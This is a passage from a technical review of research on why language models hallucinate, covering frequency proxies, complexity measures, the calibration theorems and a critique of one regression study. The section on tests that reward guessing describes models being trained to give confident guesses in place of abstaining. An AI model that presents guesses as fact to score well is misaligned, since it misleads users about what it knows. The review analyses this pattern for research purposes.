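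Wikidata stores facts as statements, such as "Jet Li, place of birth, Beijing", and some researchers count an entity's statements. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate long-tail cut-off for each category, because the typical number of statements varies between categories. The same number of statements may therefore put an artist in the long tail but not an entity from another category. Wikidata also records an entity's identifiers in outside databases, such as library catalogues. *SQuIREL* (2026) treats these identifiers as evidence of recognition by institutions and warns that systemic biases heavily influence them. A minor painting in a well-catalogued museum can have many statements and identifiers but very little text about it.

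Citation counts are a common proxy for how often researchers and papers appear in a corpus. They count only academic references, so they miss mentions in news reports, tutorials and social media. Among 603 researchers, Li and Shi found that citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in how many models recognised a person. More models recognised computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley than recognised those at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts, possibly because more people write about them online. This evidence about the proxy is indirect because Li and Shi did not count mentions in a corpus.

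### How well proxies match true counts

A few studies have compared a proxy with counts from a public corpus. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank entities in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Proxy | Entities compared | Correlation with corpus count |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 1,000 rare and 1,000 common | 0.755 |
| Page views | The 1,000 rare ones | 0.101 |
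| Page views | The 1,000 common ones | 0.408 |
| Popularity score | 525 concepts | 0.814 |
| Appearances in Wikidata statements | All of Wikidata5M | 0.255 |

The page-view figures come from Mozafari and colleagues, who counted how often entities appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train recent OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities from each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. The correlations are averages over the five types.

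The correlation of 0.755 is high largely because the study left out the 92% of sampled entities between the two extremes. If page views always separated the rare group from the common group but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75. The correlations within each group are more informative, although they probably understate the link, because counts vary less within a group than across all entities. For rare people and places, the correlation was practically zero. Page views can therefore distinguish a celebrity from an unknown person, but they don't reliably indicate which of two unknown people appears more often in the corpus.

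*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.814 between a popularity score and counts in The Pile, an older public corpus. The counts may contain errors. The total for "Dark Souls (video game)" is only 49, which is surprisingly low for such a well-known game. Perhaps the search included the words in brackets, which are in the Wikipedia title but which few writers would use.

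The Wikidata figure, from He and colleagues, is much lower than the overall figure for page views, but this doesn't show that Wikidata is the worse proxy. Their sample covered entities of every frequency, but most were fairly rare, and page views are also a poor proxy among rare entities.

### Definitions of complexity

Du and colleagues based their measures on descriptive complexity, the idea that something is complex if describing it takes a lot of effort. They used Wikipedia articles as the descriptions. Let |A(t)| be the length of the article about a term t, and let T(t) be the set of other terms that appear in it. The three measures are:

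- the length of the article, |A(t)|
- the number of other terms in the article, |T(t)|
- the summed length of those terms' own articles, Σ |A(u)| over every u in T(t)

The third measure is meant to capture background knowledge. Explaining photosynthesis, for example, requires some account of chlorophyll and carbon dioxide, which have long articles of their own. But the sum counts a passing mention the same as an essential idea. If a 300-word article about a village mentioned the Second World War, and the article about the war were 15,000 words long, the village would score higher than a chemical reaction whose article mentions twenty compounds with 500-word articles (10,000 words in total). The reaction could easily rank higher on the other two measures.

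Researchers can measure the complexity of a reasoning problem by counting its parts. Suppose a problem has two facts, "Anna is kind" and "Ben is tall", and three rules: kind people are patient, patient people are good teachers, and tall people are strong. The question is whether Anna is a good teacher. Du and colleagues counted the facts, the rules and the arguments, which are the things the statements are about (here, Anna and Ben). The problems in their dataset require no outside knowledge, so a model cannot do better on them merely because it has read more about the subject.

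The number of reasoning steps is a different measure from the number of rules. In the problem about Anna, which has three rules, a solver has to apply two, first to conclude that she is patient and then that she is a good teacher. Adding ten rules about tall people would raise the rule count to thirteen but leave the number of steps at two. Extra rules make it harder to find the right ones, while extra steps give the model more chances to make a mistake. Questions answered from memory can also take several steps. To name the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, a model has to recall the director, Steven Spielberg, and then his birthplace.

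The number of possible answers depends on the relation a question asks about. A birthday has 366 possible values, so a random guess is right about once in 366 attempts, and storing the right one takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 366). The answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit. The number of correct answers is a separate property. A person has one birthday but may have six children, and a model asked to name the children can give a list that is partly right. Another property, relational linearity, is how simply a model's internal representation of a subject maps onto that of the answer.

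Robertson and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each relation from models' average scores on questions about it. An album's artist, for instance, is usually easier to recall than its record label. This estimate is useful for making tests equally difficult, but it cannot explain why models hallucinate, because it is calculated from the errors it would have to explain.

Finally, the grammar of a question can be complex even if the fact is simple. Linguists measure grammatical complexity by counting clauses, or the words between each word and the one it depends on. "When was Marie Curie born?" has one clause. "When was Marie Curie, after whom many schools are named, born?" has two, and six words separate "Curie" from "born". Both questions ask for the same date, so a difference in accuracy between them would come from the wording. Many complicated questions replace a name with a description,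 such as "the woman who discovered polonium", which adds a reasoning step as well as a clause.

### The two meanings of article length

Du and colleagues treat a long Wikipedia article as a sign of complexity, while Robertson and colleagues treat it as a sign of familiarity. Robertson's group combines article length with page views, links, statements and three other statistics into a popularity score, assuming that a model can more easily answer questions about well-documented entities. *Machine Knowledge* also lists article length as an indicator of popularity.

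A Wikipedia article may be long because its subject takes a lot of explaining, or because many people are interested in the subject and have written about it. Wikipedia is also part of most pretraining corpora, so a longer article directly gives the model more text about the subject. If the claim about frequency and complexity is right, their effects oppose each other, and a regression on article length alone can measure only the difference between them.

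With the invented coefficients from the earlier example (−0.7 for each tenfold increase in mentions and 0.3 for each standard deviation of complexity), article length could be misleading. Suppose subjects with articles ten times as long have ten times as many mentions and are two standard deviations more complex. The coefficient for a tenfold increase in article length would then be about −0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so length would seem almost irrelevant even though mentions and complexity both had substantial effects. If the difference in complexity were three standard deviations, the coefficient would be about +0.2, and longer articles would seem to increase hallucination.

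Adding a separate measure of frequency to the regression helps, but if that measure is inaccurate, the estimated effect of length will still include part of the effect of frequency. Wikipedia mention counts are especially problematic here because a long article usually repeats its subject's name many times.

China and Luxembourg illustrate both this overlap and the disagreement between measures of complexity. Chan and colleagues counted the mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus. The other rows give the number of correct answers to two simple questions about each country.

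| Measure | China | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the corpus | 441 million | 6.8 million |
| Neighbouring countries | 14 | 3 |
| Official languages at national level | 1 | 3 |

China is more complex than Luxembourg when complexity is measured by the number of neighbouring countries, and it is also mentioned more often. If this pattern held across many countries, it would be hard to separate the effects of frequency and complexity. Luxembourg is more complex when the measure is the number of official languages, even though it has far fewer mentions.

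A single complexity score for each country would hide this reversal, because the amount of information a model needs depends on the question. For a fixed question, a researcher can calculate that amount without using article length. China's neighbours are 14 of the 192 other members of the United Nations, and identifying them takes about 69 bits. Identifying Luxembourg's three neighbours takes about 20 bits. Both figures are upper limits, because a model with information about a country's rough location can rule out most of the possible sets of neighbours.

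## Why theory expects errors on rare and unpatterned facts

General knowledge helps a model narrow down a country's neighbours but not a person's birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only guess. The number of invented birthdays should therefore depend on how many birthdays are missing from the training data. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates how many are missing from the data that are present.

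### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, drawn at random from everything people write about birthdays. Of these, 200 are singletons, meaning that no other statement in the corpus gives the same person's birthday. The other 800 repeat the birthdays of 100 well-known people, eight times each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next birthday statement will be new is

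singletons / all statements = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

This works because a statement removed at random from the corpus can be treated as the next to arrive. It is new to the remaining 999 only if it was a singleton, which has a 200 in 1,000 chance. A fresh statement from the same source should have about the same chance of being new.

The denominator is the number of statements, not the number of distinct facts. Singletons make up two-thirds of the 300 distinct birthdays in this corpus but only 20% of the statements. Singletons among NewsQA's entities likewise account for at most about a sixth of all mentions.

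The estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the true chance for a sample of 1,000 statements and within half a point for a million. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the error is usually much smaller.

### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on hallucination. Their theorem concerns an idealised model that writes statements without a prompt, and the hallucination rate is the share of all these statements that are false. They make four assumptions:

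- The training data contain no errors. Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes.
- The facts are arbitrary. Given the training data, every statement outside them is equally likely to be true. An example is what a particular person ate for lunch on a particular day, and where.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- The model is calibrated, or nearly so.

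A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. Kalai and Vempala group a language model's statements by the probability with which the model generates them. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average frequency of the statements in real text. Different wordings of one fact count as the same statement.

The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate that about 20% of real birthday statements give a birthday missing from the training data. If a model generated only birthdays found in that data, they would make up 100% of its output but only about 80% of real birthday statements, so its probabilities for them would be too high. A calibrated model must therefore generate birthdays missing from the data about 20% of the time. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and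 nearly all of them are false, so about 20% of the model's birthday statements are hallucinations.

The full bound subtracts three terms from the singleton share. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from perfect calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term mainly allows for new statements that happen to be true, and the fourth for sampling error.

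For the 1,000 birthdays, the 20% is an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum, because the terms subtracted in the bound exceed it. The third term is 82 percentage points, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones, and the fourth is 22 points. The theorem is more useful for facts with more false alternatives. If a lunch could involve any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 restaurants, only one description in a million is true, and the third term shrinks to 0.03 points. With a million training documents, the fourth is 0.7 points, so a singleton share of 20% would guarantee a hallucination rate of at least about 19%, less any miscalibration.

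This lower limit on the hallucination rate could not be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that repeats known facts 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. The model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

The argument does not show that errors are unavoidable on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to articles. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes, so few references should appear only once. Models still often invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every reference alongside everything else it has to learn.

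The theorem makes errors unavoidable only on birthdays that the model has never read. A model could memorise every birthday it had read once, so the theorem does not force errors on singletons either. The share of singletons only indicates how common unread birthdays are. The theorem therefore predicts different error rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all statements about lunches are singletons but few references are, a calibrated model should invent many more lunches than references.

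The theorem gives a reason to expect errors on a fact the training data never mentions, but not on one it mentions at least once. It therefore cannot explain why accuracy in Kandpal and colleagues' study kept rising as the number of relevant documents grew from ten to ten thousand. Explaining that rise requires a theory of how models store or recall facts, such as one in which a rare fact leaves a signal too weak to distinguish from noise.

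### From classifying statements to generating them

Models make mistakes on facts that follow a pattern as well as on those that don't, such as birthdays and lunches. To cover both cases, Kalai and colleagues compared generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

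They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

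generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The generative error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If the model is calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, the last two terms are small, so the model makes errors at least about twice as often when generating as when classifying.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E. The E false statements make up half the test in equal proportions, so each accounts for 1/(2E) of it. Each accepted false statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

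If the classifier rejects true statements that make up 20% of real text, this adds 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because true statements are half the test. A calibrated model generates statements below the threshold as often as they occur in real text, which in this case is 20% of the time. At most V of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so true statements account for at most V/E of the output and the rest of the 20% must be false.

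For example, if 20% of real birthday statements concern people the model has never read about, the classifier has no basis for accepting their true birthdays over false ones. Rejecting every date for these people gives a misclassification rate of 10%. Doubling that rate gives 20%, the same result as the Good–Turing argument.

Kalai and colleagues use this result to prove a second singleton theorem, for models that answer prompts and can abstain. This theorem treats an abstention as a valid response and counts a prompt as a singleton only if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. The table shows how many percentage points each theorem subtracts from the singleton share for birthdays, excluding the amount subtracted for miscalibration.

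| Source of the subtraction | Kalai and Vempala | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only 364 false dates per person | 82 | 0.5 |
| Sampling error, 1,000 training examples | 22 | 242 |
| Sampling error, 1 million examples | 0.7 | 12 |
| Sampling error, 100 million examples | 0.07 | 1.5 |

The second theorem requires more data but applies to birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton share of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

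### Patterns that a model cannot represent

Classifiers also fail when their design cannot express the pattern that separates true from false, and by the same inequality, these failures lead to generative errors. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings.

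Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model assigns the same probabilities to the next word after each. If it chooses "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first prompt and q after the second, so its average error rate is always one half. More training text would not lower that rate, even if it contained both sentences many times.

DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" probably has a similar cause. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out. The same question can be hard for one model and easy for another, and a complexity score based only on the question would not reflect that difference.

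A pattern can also be too hard to compute. A secure cipher follows an exact rule, but no efficient program can decrypt a message without the key. A calibrated model that attempts an answer will almost always be wrong.

The theory implies that the effect of frequency depends on whether a language model can learn a pattern. Hardly anyone has written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can still get it right. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, has to be mentioned itself because the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays. In a logistic regression that adds a frequency term to a complexity term, a tenfold increase in mentions changes the odds of error by the same factor for both kinds of fact. Including the product of the two predictors would let that factor vary with complexity.

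### Why the theorems concern base models

Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated because it penalises the model for giving low probability to real text. Suppose the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability make up 60% of real text but only 50% of the model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should learn it during training.

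OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, fit this explanation. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. On multiple-choice questions the base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same contrast with free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question and used another model to group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence.

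Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format. This is good but indirect evidence for the theorems' assumption, because Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on questions, while Kalai and Vempala compare a model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in text.

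If post-training breaks calibration, the theorems no longer set a useful minimum for the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". Their theorem implies that this system must be badly calibrated, but a developer could still build it.

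### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, an answer with probability c of being correct has an expected score of c. Even a random guess at a birthday therefore gains 1/365 of a point on average.

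Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

They propose that each question state a confidence target t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

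c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. The table gives the expected score at three levels of confidence. Abstaining scores zero throughout.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1 point) | t = 0.9 (lose 9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.0 |

Some tests already penalise errors. The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, is equivalent to a target of 0.5.

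The scoring rule can change how strongly frequency predicts hallucination. A model is usually more confident about well-known subjects than obscure ones. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it scores best by answering questions about both, so it hallucinates where its knowledge has gaps. A penalty turns many of these hallucinations into abstentions. The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing raises scores, but how much hallucination this explains depends on how closely developers train and select models for those scores.

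### Abstention with limited memory

Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of their work that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This seriously limits what the theorems prove about assistants. But to abstain at the right times, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from similar false claims. Guo and Li (2026) showed in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that this also takes memory.

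In their setting, the training data include every true fact, and the model never has to guess because it may reject any claim. A model with limited memory minimises the usual training penalty by giving the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction of the false claims. If the model uses b bits of memory per fact, that fraction is 1/2^b.

With 10 bits per fact, the model would accept about one false claim in 1,000. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so the model would accept about one false date for every three people. Raising the confidence needed for an answer would not help, because any threshold that excluded the false claims would also exclude the facts. As the number of possible claims grows without limit, a model can avoid accepting any false ones only if it has unlimited memory or rejects everything.

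Guo and Li trained a small network with 15,145 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, it gave some strings outside that set the same high confidence as those in it. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). It stored 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error rates it reached.

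This result supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion about invented references, since it shows that limited memory can cause hallucinations even when the training data contain every fact. It does not show that hallucinations are most common for rare facts, because Guo and Li gave all facts equal weight.

### Giving up calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, an uncalibrated model might avoid the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that within Kalai and Vempala's framework this works only if the model never says anything new. They define the innovation rate as the share of a model's statements that are not in its training data. With probability at least 1 − d,

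hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d × U))

where K is the largest possible number of facts and U is the number of statements missing from the training data. Suppose that K is a millionth of U and that 5% of a model's statements are new. Setting d to 0.01 shows that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of those new statements are false. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters because it forces a model to make new statements whenever the training data are incomplete.

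The framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a correct sum that nobody would write down counts as a hallucination. The result is therefore convincing for facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is, but not for facts that a model can work out. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping the model from saying new things.

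### Singletons that follow a pattern

Some facts that appear only once are easy to predict. Kalai and Vempala discuss "predictable eaters", people whose lunches follow a habit. If someone has the same sandwich at the same café every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly describe a lunch that is missing from its training data.

A relaxed version of the theorem allows for some predictability by multiplying the third term by r, the ratio of the most likely unseen statement's probability to the average unseen statement's probability. In the earlier lunch example, the third term was 0.03 percentage points. If r is 1,000, it becomes 30 points, and a singleton share of 20% no longer guarantees any hallucination.

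Kalai and Vempala respond by excluding predictable facts and applying the theorem only to arbitrary ones. This keeps the theorem valid but makes it harder to use, because many real facts are partly predictable. A name may suggest a nationality, and a career may narrow down a birth year, but neither reveals the day of birth. Counting every fact that appears only once in a real corpus could therefore overstate the minimum hallucination rate.

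Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave a widely repeated fact appearing only once. Researchers can avoid both problems by training small models on invented facts, so that they control how often each fact appears and whether it follows a pattern.

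## A regression that tested frequency and complexity together

The singleton theorems give a minimum error rate for facts that a model has never read, but they don't show how strongly frequency and complexity affect hallucination in a real model. In September 2023, Du and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tried to estimate both effects at once. They gave five OpenAI models the same questions, had people check the answers, and fitted a logistic regression to each model's results. Those models are now obsolete, but the study is still the clearest example of the method. Its tables don't fully support several of its conclusions.

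Du and colleagues were dissatisfied with summarizing a model by a single hallucination rate, because that rate depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose model A hallucinates on 10% of questions about common subjects and 50% of questions about rare ones, while model B hallucinates on 20% and 30%. If 80% of the questions are about common subjects, A has the lower overall rate, 18% against 22%. If only half are about common subjects, B has the lower overall rate, 25% against 30%. A regression avoids this problem by comparing models at the same values of frequency and complexity.

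The study has three tasks, which separately test whether a model can remember facts, reason about relations, and follow instructions. Only the first task measures both corpus frequency and concept complexity.

### A definition based on instructions

Du and colleagues define a hallucination as output that violates the user's instructions. They wanted a definition that works for fiction, where the user asks for things that are not true.

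This definition covers much more than false or unsupported statements presented as fact. If a user tells a model to assume that insulators conduct electricity, and the model reasons from the fact that they do not, that counts as a hallucination even though the model's premise is true. A logical error in a puzzle also counts. The hallucination rates from the three tasks therefore measure rather different failures. The broad definition makes little difference for the memory task, because the annotators looked only for factual errors.

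### Two hundred rare terms

For the memory task, Du and colleagues took article titles from WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and counted how often each term appeared in Wikipedia. They sampled 200 rare terms, inserted each into the same template, and asked the models to describe or explain it. Differences in wording therefore could not explain why some terms caused more errors than others.

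It is unclear how rare the terms were. Du and colleagues first say they came from the lowest 10% by frequency, but later, in the experimental setup and results, they give the figure as 30%. Either way, the study compares rare terms only with slightly less rare ones, not with well-known subjects, which limits how much of an effect it could detect.

The five models were GPT-3, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. All ran at a temperature of 1, which means they picked each word at random according to the probabilities they had learned. A second run would have produced somewhat different answers, and probably different errors.

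Two annotators checked every answer, which counted as free of hallucination only if neither found a factual error. This rule catches errors that one annotator misses, but it also includes false alarms from both. If each annotator independently objected to 5% of the correct answers, the rule would mislabel almost 10% of them. A measured hallucination rate of 19.5% would then correspond to a true rate of about 11%, assuming the annotators caught every real error. Du and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

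The paper also doesn't explain how the annotators treated abstentions. An answer of "I don't know" contains no factual error, so they presumably counted it as free of hallucination. If the models abstained more often on the rarest terms, the regression would understate how much less the models knew about those terms.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 19.5% of the terms, or 39 of the 200. The denominator here is all questions.

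### The coefficients

The table gives each model's coefficients for frequency and complexity, with the odds ratios they imply. The p-values are for the frequency coefficients. Du and colleagues mark no complexity coefficient as significant, even at the 10% level.

| Model | Frequency coefficient | Odds ratio | p-value | Complexity coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.22 | 0.80 | above 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.26 |
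| text-davinci-001 | −0.36 | 0.70 | below 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.35 | 0.70 | below 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −0.53 | 0.59 | below 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | −0.53 | 0.59 | below 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.30 |

All ten coefficients have the expected sign: hallucination falls with frequency and rises with complexity. Du and colleagues also write that both factors are statistically significant in four of the models. For frequency, this is true only at the lenient 10% threshold. At the usual 5% threshold, frequency is significant for two models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table does not support the claim for complexity at all.

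Complexity may still have an effect. Du and colleagues give no standard errors, but we can infer a minimum from the missing significance marks. A coefficient with a p-value above 0.1 is less than 1.645 standard errors from zero, so the standard error of GPT-4's complexity coefficient must be at least 0.26/1.645, or about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is then at least as wide as 0.95 to 1.77. The data are therefore compatible both with no effect and with one that raises the odds of hallucination by about three-quarters for each unit of complexity.

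The models all answered questions about the same 200 terms, and their training data probably overlapped a great deal, so the five positive complexity coefficients are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the terms with high complexity scores happened to be difficult for some other reason, all five coefficients would tend to be positive. The same caution applies to the five negative coefficients for frequency, though other evidence, such as Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with deleted documents, also supports a frequency effect.

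The effect sizes are hard to interpret because Du and colleagues do not state the units of either predictor. If one unit of frequency is a doubling, GPT-4's hallucination rate would fall from 19.5% to about 5% when a term became eight times as frequent. If one unit is a tenfold increase, the same change in frequency would lower the rate only to about 13%.

It is also unclear what the complexity coefficient measures. The study describes three measures of complexity, but the table has only one coefficient for each model, with no explanation of how the measures were combined. In discussing the results, Du and colleagues refer to "the length of the terms", which suggests that they may have used article length alone. A long article can also be a sign that a subject is well known, which could have cancelled out part of any effect of complexity.

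Du and colleagues conclude that developers could reduce hallucination by giving rare and complex examples more weight in training. The idea is reasonable to test, but they didn't train any models, and a regression on existing models can't establish that it would work.

### A missing minus sign

The study's regression formula, written for two predictors, is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2))

The standard formula has a minus sign before the bracketed sum. Without it, every coefficient has the opposite meaning. For example, GPT-4's frequency coefficient of −0.53 would mean that each additional unit of frequency multiplies the odds of hallucination by 1.70, so models would hallucinate more about more common terms.

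The formula almost certainly contains a misprint. Directly below it, Du and colleagues explain that a one-unit rise multiplies the risk by exp(b), which gives the usual direction, and they interpret all their results that way. Statistical software also fits the standard version by default. Still, a reader who took the formula literally would draw the opposite conclusion from the table.

### Are better models less sensitive?

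Du and colleagues also state that models with lower hallucination rates are generally less sensitive to the two factors. The frequency coefficients show the opposite pattern, as they are largest for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the two newest models, and smallest for GPT-3. The complexity coefficients show no clear trend, since GPT-3.5-turbo has the smallest and GPT-4 the second largest.

Even if the statement refers to percentage points, it doesn't hold for GPT-4 compared with GPT-3. The same odds ratio changes a low rate by fewer points than a rate near 50%, so a good model could have a larger coefficient and still be less affected. But one more unit of frequency would lower GPT-4's rate by 7 points, from 19.5% to 12.5%. With a coefficient of −0.22, GPT-3's rate could fall by at most 5.5 points, whatever its starting value. The statement could hold for GPT-4 compared with the two text-davinci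 models, whose rates could fall by up to about 9 points.

The coefficients are too imprecise to show that better models are more sensitive to frequency. GPT-3's true coefficient could easily be as large as GPT-4's.

### Reasoning with facts and rules

The second task used logic puzzles from the RuleTaker dataset, with facts and rules like those about Anna and Ben in the earlier example. Du and colleagues first showed the models three to five solved examples. The number of examples made no significant difference to GPT-3.5-turbo (p = 0.53), which they take as a sign that it already understood the task.

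The models sometimes reached the right answer through wrong steps. Du and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning against a symbolic calculation and counted a response as free of hallucination only if both the answer and the steps were correct. GPT-4's responses met this standard on 57% of the puzzles.

| Coefficient for each additional | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-001 |
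|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 0.093* | 0.037** | 0.064* | 0.068* |
| Rule | 0.20* | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| Argument | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.052 |

One asterisk means p < 0.05 and two mean p < 0.01. The original table has only zeros for GPT-3, probably because the model failed so many puzzles that there was nothing to fit.

Du and colleagues again describe all the predictors as significant, but the table is less clear-cut. The number of facts is significant at the 5% level for all four models, the number of rules only for GPT-4, and the number of arguments for none. Even so, this is much better evidence about complexity than the memory task provides. It concerns the complexity of an inference, though, and a model that often fails on puzzles with twenty facts may still recall a complicated treaty accurately. The regression also leaves out the number of reasoning steps. If puzzles with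 more facts tend to need more steps, the coefficient for facts will include some of their effect.

### Odds mistaken for rates

GPT-4's coefficient of 0.20 means that each additional rule multiplies its odds of hallucinating by exp(0.20), or 1.22. Du and colleagues interpret 1.22 as the multiplier for the hallucination rate, but the two multipliers differ substantially when the rate is as high as GPT-4's.

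GPT-4 failed 43% of the puzzles, so its odds of failure were 0.43/0.57, or 0.754. One more rule raises the odds to 0.754 × 1.22 = 0.921, which is a probability of 0.921/1.921, or about 48%. The failure rate rises by a factor of 1.12, roughly half the increase that Du and colleagues report.

The gap widens as more rules are added:

| Extra rules | Failure rate, from the odds | Failure rate if 1.22 multiplied the rate |
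|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 48% | 53% |
| 3 | 58% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 117% |

The last figure is impossible, which shows that an odds ratio can't be a ratio of probabilities. The mistake would hardly have mattered if failures had been rare. If GPT-4 had failed 5% of the puzzles, one more rule would have raised the failure rate to 6.0%, a factor of 1.21.

The other two coefficients need the same correction. Each additional fact multiplies GPT-4's rate by 1.05 rather than 1.09, and each additional argument multiplies it by 1.07 rather than 1.13. The mistake changes only the size of the results, not their direction or significance.

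### Reasoning from false premises

The third task tested whether models could follow an instruction to reason from false premises. Du and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the statements in chains of reasoning about everyday knowledge to make them false, such as "insulators are conductive". People checked the resulting 150 items. The models had to judge whether the statements in each item were consistent with one another or contradictory.

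The predictor was how much less probable the false version of a statement was than the true version. The idea is that pretraining teaches a model to avoid improbable text, which may conflict with an instruction to accept such text. The coefficient was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.015 to 0.17, and significant at the 5% level for GPT-3, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 both had relatively high hallucination rates on this task. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 failed because it wasn't trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4 because it was such a strong language model that it resisted false statements. As evidence, they write that the drop in probability was larger for GPT-4 than for the other models. But they had no access to the OpenAI models' probabilities and calculated every model's probabilities with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller public model. The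 drop for a given statement was therefore the same for every model, so it can't explain why GPT-4 did worse than another model. GPT-4's coefficient, 0.11, was also not significant.

### Later regressions

Nobody appears to have replicated the study or published a reply to these problems. Du and colleagues posted the preprint on 11 September 2023 and have not revised it. A replication would be easier today, because researchers could use a model with a public pretraining corpus and count the terms in that corpus instead of in Wikipedia.

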